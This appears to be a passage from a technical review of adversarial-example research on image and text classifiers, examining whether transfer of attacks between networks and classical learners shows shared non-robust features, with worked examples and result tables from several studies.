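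Results on text are just as mixed. Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, tested classifiers against TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with similar ones until a classifier changes its answer. On IMDB film reviews, it reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of 0-1 networks with one hidden layer from 82% to 51%, while comparable sigmoid networks fell to 0%. A convolutional 0-1 ensemble fell to 0.2%. Changing how that ensemble combined information across a review raised its accuracy under attack to 67.9%, so robustness did not depend on the loss alone.

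TextFooler uses the classifier's output probabilities to guide its search, and Xue and Roshan suggest that eight yes-or-no votes provide too little information for this. That can't fully explain the result, because a random forest of eight trees also gives coarse probabilities, and its accuracy fell to 11% on the same reviews. They also write that a public challenge to attack their CIFAR-10 image models "remains undefeated". The challenge concerns particular ensembles, and Xue's own experiments had already fooled single 0-1 networks almost every time.

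## Whether transfer shows that models use the same features

Researchers often treat transfer as evidence of what models have learned. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), for instance, notes that examples made for a convolutional network may also fool a decision tree, and suggests that such perturbations may carry information about the class the attacker is aiming for. The argument from transfer to shared features has two premises and a conclusion:

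1. A perturbation that fools two models has changed a feature that both of them use.
2. Many perturbations fool two models, including models of different kinds.
3. Different kinds of model therefore use many of the same features.

Even frequent transfer would not prove that two models share features, because one perturbation can change several features at once. Suppose model A's score is 3x₁ + x₂ and model B's is −x₁ + 3x₂, and each model assigns the positive class when its score is above zero. Their gradients are at right angles, so an L2 step along A's gradient leaves B's score unchanged. For an input that both models classify as positive, an FGSM step against A lowers both x₁ and x₂ by ε. This reduces A's score by 4ε and B's by 2ε, so the attack can fool both models even though their scores depend on orthogonal combinations of the inputs.

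General fragility can also produce transfer, as it may have done with the forests that classified 8s and 9s. Transfer can also occur when models rely on different features but have boundaries that lie close together. For example, one classifier might recognise a 7 by its horizontal bar and another by the absence of a closed loop, and a perturbation that moves the 7 towards a 0 weakens both kinds of evidence. Tramèr and colleagues found that boundaries were close even in the direction of ordinary images from another class, which may mean only that both models were accurate.

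Finally, errors can coincide by chance. If the source mislabels 50% of the altered images and the target 40%, and the errors are independent, 20% of the images will fool both. The conditional transfer rate is then 40%, which looks substantial but equals the target's error rate on the images that did not fool the source.

Transfer is also imperfect evidence of shared features because sharing is mutual, but adversarial examples can transfer well in only one direction. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that examples from VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but Inception-v2's examples transferred poorly to VGG networks. Transfer rates therefore also depend on other factors, such as how sensitive each target is.

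### Whether models choose the same wrong label

Fragility and chance could explain why two models both misclassify an image, but they do little to explain why both would give it the same wrong label. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested for this agreement by taking adversarial examples made for their maxout network and comparing its wrong labels with those of a shallow RBF network and a linear softmax classifier.

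| Classifier | Same label as the maxout network, over all the network's errors | Same label, where both models err |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Agreement over all the network's errors depends largely on how often the other classifier fails, because every correct answer counts as a disagreement. The RBF network misclassified only about 29% of these examples, so it could not have agreed on more than that. Agreement on images where both models err is stronger evidence of shared features, because it excludes the other classifier's correct answers. Two models that chose independently and evenly among the nine wrong digits would agree only 11% of the time.

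That baseline is probably too low, because models give some wrong labels more often than others. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network images of pure noise, it labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. If two classifiers each mislabelled altered 4s as 9s 60% of the time and as each of the other eight wrong digits 5% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.6² + 8 × 0.05² = 38% of their shared errors. The linear classifier's 84.6% is far above this, but the RBF network's 54.3% is much less striking. Comparing the models' wrong labels on different images of the same digit would have given a proper baseline.

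The RBF network agreed with the linear classifier in 53.6% of cases, about as often as it agreed with the maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that its behaviour had a strong linear component. In a separate test with ε = 0.25, however, its average confidence was only 1.2% on the adversarial examples it got wrong, compared with 60.6% on unaltered images. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) found that relatively few adversarial examples transferred between deeper RBF networks and ordinary convolutional ones.

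The models in Papernot and colleagues' 2016 matrix often disagreed. The SVM and the decision tree each misclassified about 90% of the images altered using logistic regression, but the five-model ensemble misclassified only about 44%. On the other 56%, logistic regression, the SVM and the tree cannot all have chosen the same wrong digit, because three matching votes would have decided the ensemble's answer.

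### Training on adversarial examples

A more direct test is whether a model can learn anything useful from the perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes each input, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible, and non-robust otherwise.

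For example, suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The attacker can change each by 0.2.

| Feature | Accuracy when used alone | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| B | Over 99.9% | 0.98 | −0.98 |

Feature B predicts the class almost perfectly, but the attacker can reverse it. If the two features are independent and normally distributed within each class, the most accurate linear classifier gives B 250 times as much weight as A. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it does not penalize a model for relying on B.

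To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a ResNet-50 assigned it to the next class in the list, then relabeled the image as that class. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but had a faint pattern that made the network classify it as a frog, and its new label was "frog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. In another version, they chose the new class at random.

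| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more informative. A network that had learned from what people can see would classify real dogs as frogs and get nearly every test image wrong. Instead, the new network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the next class only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, a network trained on the resulting images gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time, so relabelling alone does not produce the effect.

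A weakness of the random version is that robust features can contribute to its accuracy. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 of its 88 points of accuracy to them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling, its average is zero for images with either label. If the attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, the averages become +0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog", and a new model can learn the correct rule from that difference. In the next-class version, the feature still indicates the original class, so it would mislead the new model.

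Ilyas and colleagues then connected this kind of learning to transfer. They trained five neural network architectures on the next-class images and, separately, measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the perturbed images were also easier to fool, including when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. This supports the idea that transfer comes from shared non-robust features, but with only five architectures, another property could explain both results. The experiment also did not include classical classifiers.

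*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, concludes from such findings that the features behind adversarial examples do not come only from overfitting to noise in one training set. The experiments support this conclusion for the perturbations Ilyas and colleagues used, but not for every adversarial example.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

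Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. The attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the source, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, y is the true label, and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same task. It therefore pushes f towards the wrong label but keeps the other ten on the correct one. Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network, then repeated the next-class training experiment with them. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

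| Attack | Fools the source | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after next-class training, true labels | Same, next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

An adversarial example therefore need not contain a pattern that other models use. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that the result strengthens the evidence connecting transfer to shared features, because the new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from the examples that did not transfer. They add that Nakkiran's examples fit the trend they had found across the five architectures.

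The perturbations may contain useful features of the original class, because keeping the ten other networks on the true label may strengthen those features. The training experiment pairs them with the wrong label, which makes the failure to learn less surprising and could explain why accuracy on the true labels fell to 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD also differ from those of Ilyas and colleagues. Under the L∞ budget, the new network predicted the next-class label more often than the true one. The kind of feature a network learns from such images therefore depends on the attack and other details of the experiment.

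Nakkiran also questions the definition of a non-robust feature. One can take any robust feature and add a term that is constant on real data but changes sharply under attack. The sum is as useful as the original feature but not robust, so by this definition every dataset has non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such combinations could not explain their training results, because an attack would reverse only the useless term and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label.

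Another of Nakkiran's examples uses data with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% are mislabelled. Because the pixels are at about −1 or +1, a linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised 99.9% of the labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Vulnerability can come from fitting mislabelled data, much as it can for a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1.

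### Patterns that depend on the training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should be useful whatever the training method. They used another of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions, which takes an original image and adjusts an unrelated one until a network's internal values for the two match. The adjusted image is then given the original's label. It contains mainly non-robust features if the network had ordinary training, and mainly robust ones if it had adversarial training.

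Li and colleagues trained networks on these images in four ways. One method used the labels directly. The other three trained networks without labels, by matching altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise, and then passed what the networks had learned to a linear classifier. The researchers divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

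A ratio of 0.307 is low but probably better than guessing, since it would mean an accuracy of about 18% even if the method scored only 60% on ordinary images. Training without labels also does little to reward preserving a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting the label. The result therefore shows that some training methods make little use of these patterns, but the patterns could still be predictive.

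The training method affects how well adversarial examples transfer. Li and colleagues found that they transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. In Xue's CIFAR-10 experiments, changing only the training method also greatly reduced transfer. If two networks can differ this much, a classical learner trained on the same data will not necessarily use a network's non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues also allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of these features.

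### One image with patterns of two classes

If transfer comes from shared features, one would expect two fooled models to give the same wrong label. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues tested how often this happens between networks in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). In one experiment, they chose a random wrong label for each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked a ResNet-18, either alone or together with a DenseNet-121. They then tested the resulting images on a VGG-16.

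| Networks attacked | ResNet-18 not fooled | Only ResNet-18 fooled | Both fooled, different labels | Both fooled, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 1,988 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

When the attack used only the ResNet-18, the two networks gave the same label on 63% of the images that fooled both. This is better evidence than the 2014 test because the wrong label was chosen at random. If the VGG-16 just tended to mistake cats for dogs, its errors would match a label picked at random from the nine wrong ones only about 11% of the time. The baseline is slightly higher in practice, because the attack fails more often on difficult labels.

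Attacking the DenseNet-121 as well nearly doubled the number of images on which the ResNet-18 and the VGG-16 gave the same wrong label. Waseda and colleagues suggest that an attack on several networks has to use features the networks share.

To explain why models sometimes give the same adversarial example different labels, Waseda and colleagues propose that one image can contain non-robust features of two classes, which the models weight differently. They perturbed images so that a ResNet-18 would classify them as one random class and a VGG-16 as another, then trained new networks on the images with one class or the other as the label. With the ResNet-18's class as the label, the new networks reached 51.3% and 53.9% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. With the VGG-16's class, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%. Waseda and colleagues describe every result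 as above chance, but 10.2% is about what guessing would give. Their labels were also random, so robust features could have leaked into the training images, as Goh described.

The proposal makes the theory harder to test using labels alone, because matching labels would indicate shared features and different labels would indicate shared features with different weights. Training new models on the perturbed images is a separate check, and the 10.2% result shows that the check can fail.

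### Adversarially trained networks

Later papers disagree about which features cause transfer. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to non-robust features, which adversarial training discourages a network from using. Yet adversarially trained networks are often better sources of transferable examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also found this, up to a certain training budget, and proposes that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. In a 2025 comparison, *Defense That Attacks* found that transfer was strongest between adversarially trained networks, and suggests that such networks share features that are more meaningful to people.

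The two views can both be right, because a perturbation can weaken a robust feature without reversing it, and several such changes together may change the label. But inferring shared features from transfer and then using them to explain transfer is circular. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), for example, uses transfer to measure shared features. It finds that universal perturbations, each designed to work on many images, transfer less than ordinary ones, and infers that networks share fewer of the features behind them. But universal perturbations may also transfer less because they are weaker on each image.

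In their 2026 study of ImageNet networks, Wang and colleagues avoided this circularity by comparing the networks' gradients separately from transfer. Adversarially trained networks had similar gradients, and ordinary PGD transferred between them about as well as OPS, an attack designed to transfer. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on how similar the networks are than on how sophisticated the attack is. Similar gradients show that two networks respond to the same changes in the input, but they don't show which patterns in the training data led to those responses.

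*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by overlapping them. A linear SVM on pixels has no hidden units in which features could overlap, so superposition alone could not explain why the SVM misclassifies adversarial examples made for a network.

### Evidence for a network and a classical learner

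Several observations would make shared features a more likely explanation for transfer than the alternatives. Some researchers have made these observations for a network and a classical learner, but others have so far tested only networks.

| Observation | Explanation it would weaken | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The network's examples cause many more errors than random changes of the same size | General fragility | Charles and colleagues, for linear SVMs |
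| Both models give the same wrong label far more often than chance predicts | Coinciding errors | Goodfellow and colleagues, for a linear softmax classifier, without a baseline for favoured labels |
| The classical learner gives a wrong label that the attacker chose at random | Natural resemblance between classes | Waseda and colleagues, between networks only |
| The two models' input gradients point in similar directions | Nearby boundaries with different features behind them | Demontis and colleagues, for linear and RBF SVMs |
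| A classical learner trained on the network's relabelled examples classifies ordinary images correctly | A pattern peculiar to the network | Ilyas and colleagues, between networks only |

Trees have no gradient to compare, but for linear models the gradient evidence is especially direct, because the gradient shows exactly how the model weights each pixel. In Demontis and colleagues' test on 8s and 9s, a linear SVM's gradient was closely aligned with a network's when both were strongly regularised but much less so when neither was, so the same two kinds of model may share many features or few.

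*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) measures how useful and how robust different linear features of real data are, which is closer to a classical version of the feature experiments. Engstrom and colleagues take the results as further evidence that useful non-robust features exist. A linear classifier could learn such features, but their existence does not show that a particular network also uses them.

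Researchers could run the relabelling test on classical learners using the CIFAR-10 images that Ilyas and colleagues published. They would train logistic regression, a forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the next-class images, then compare how often each gave the true label and the next-class label on ordinary photographs. The nearest-neighbour classifier would probably favour the next-class label, because the perturbations have an L2 size of at most 0.5, small compared with the distance between most photographs. This would mean that it was learning from the visible content instead of the network's pattern, which would be consistent with its resistance to transferred examples on MNIST.

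Logistic regression might learn the network's pattern, but the source model should not be linear. Engstrom and colleagues note that d + 1 points labelled by a linear model with d inputs can be enough to recover that model. A linear learner could then do well just by recovering the source's weights, which would not show that it would have found the same feature in the original data.
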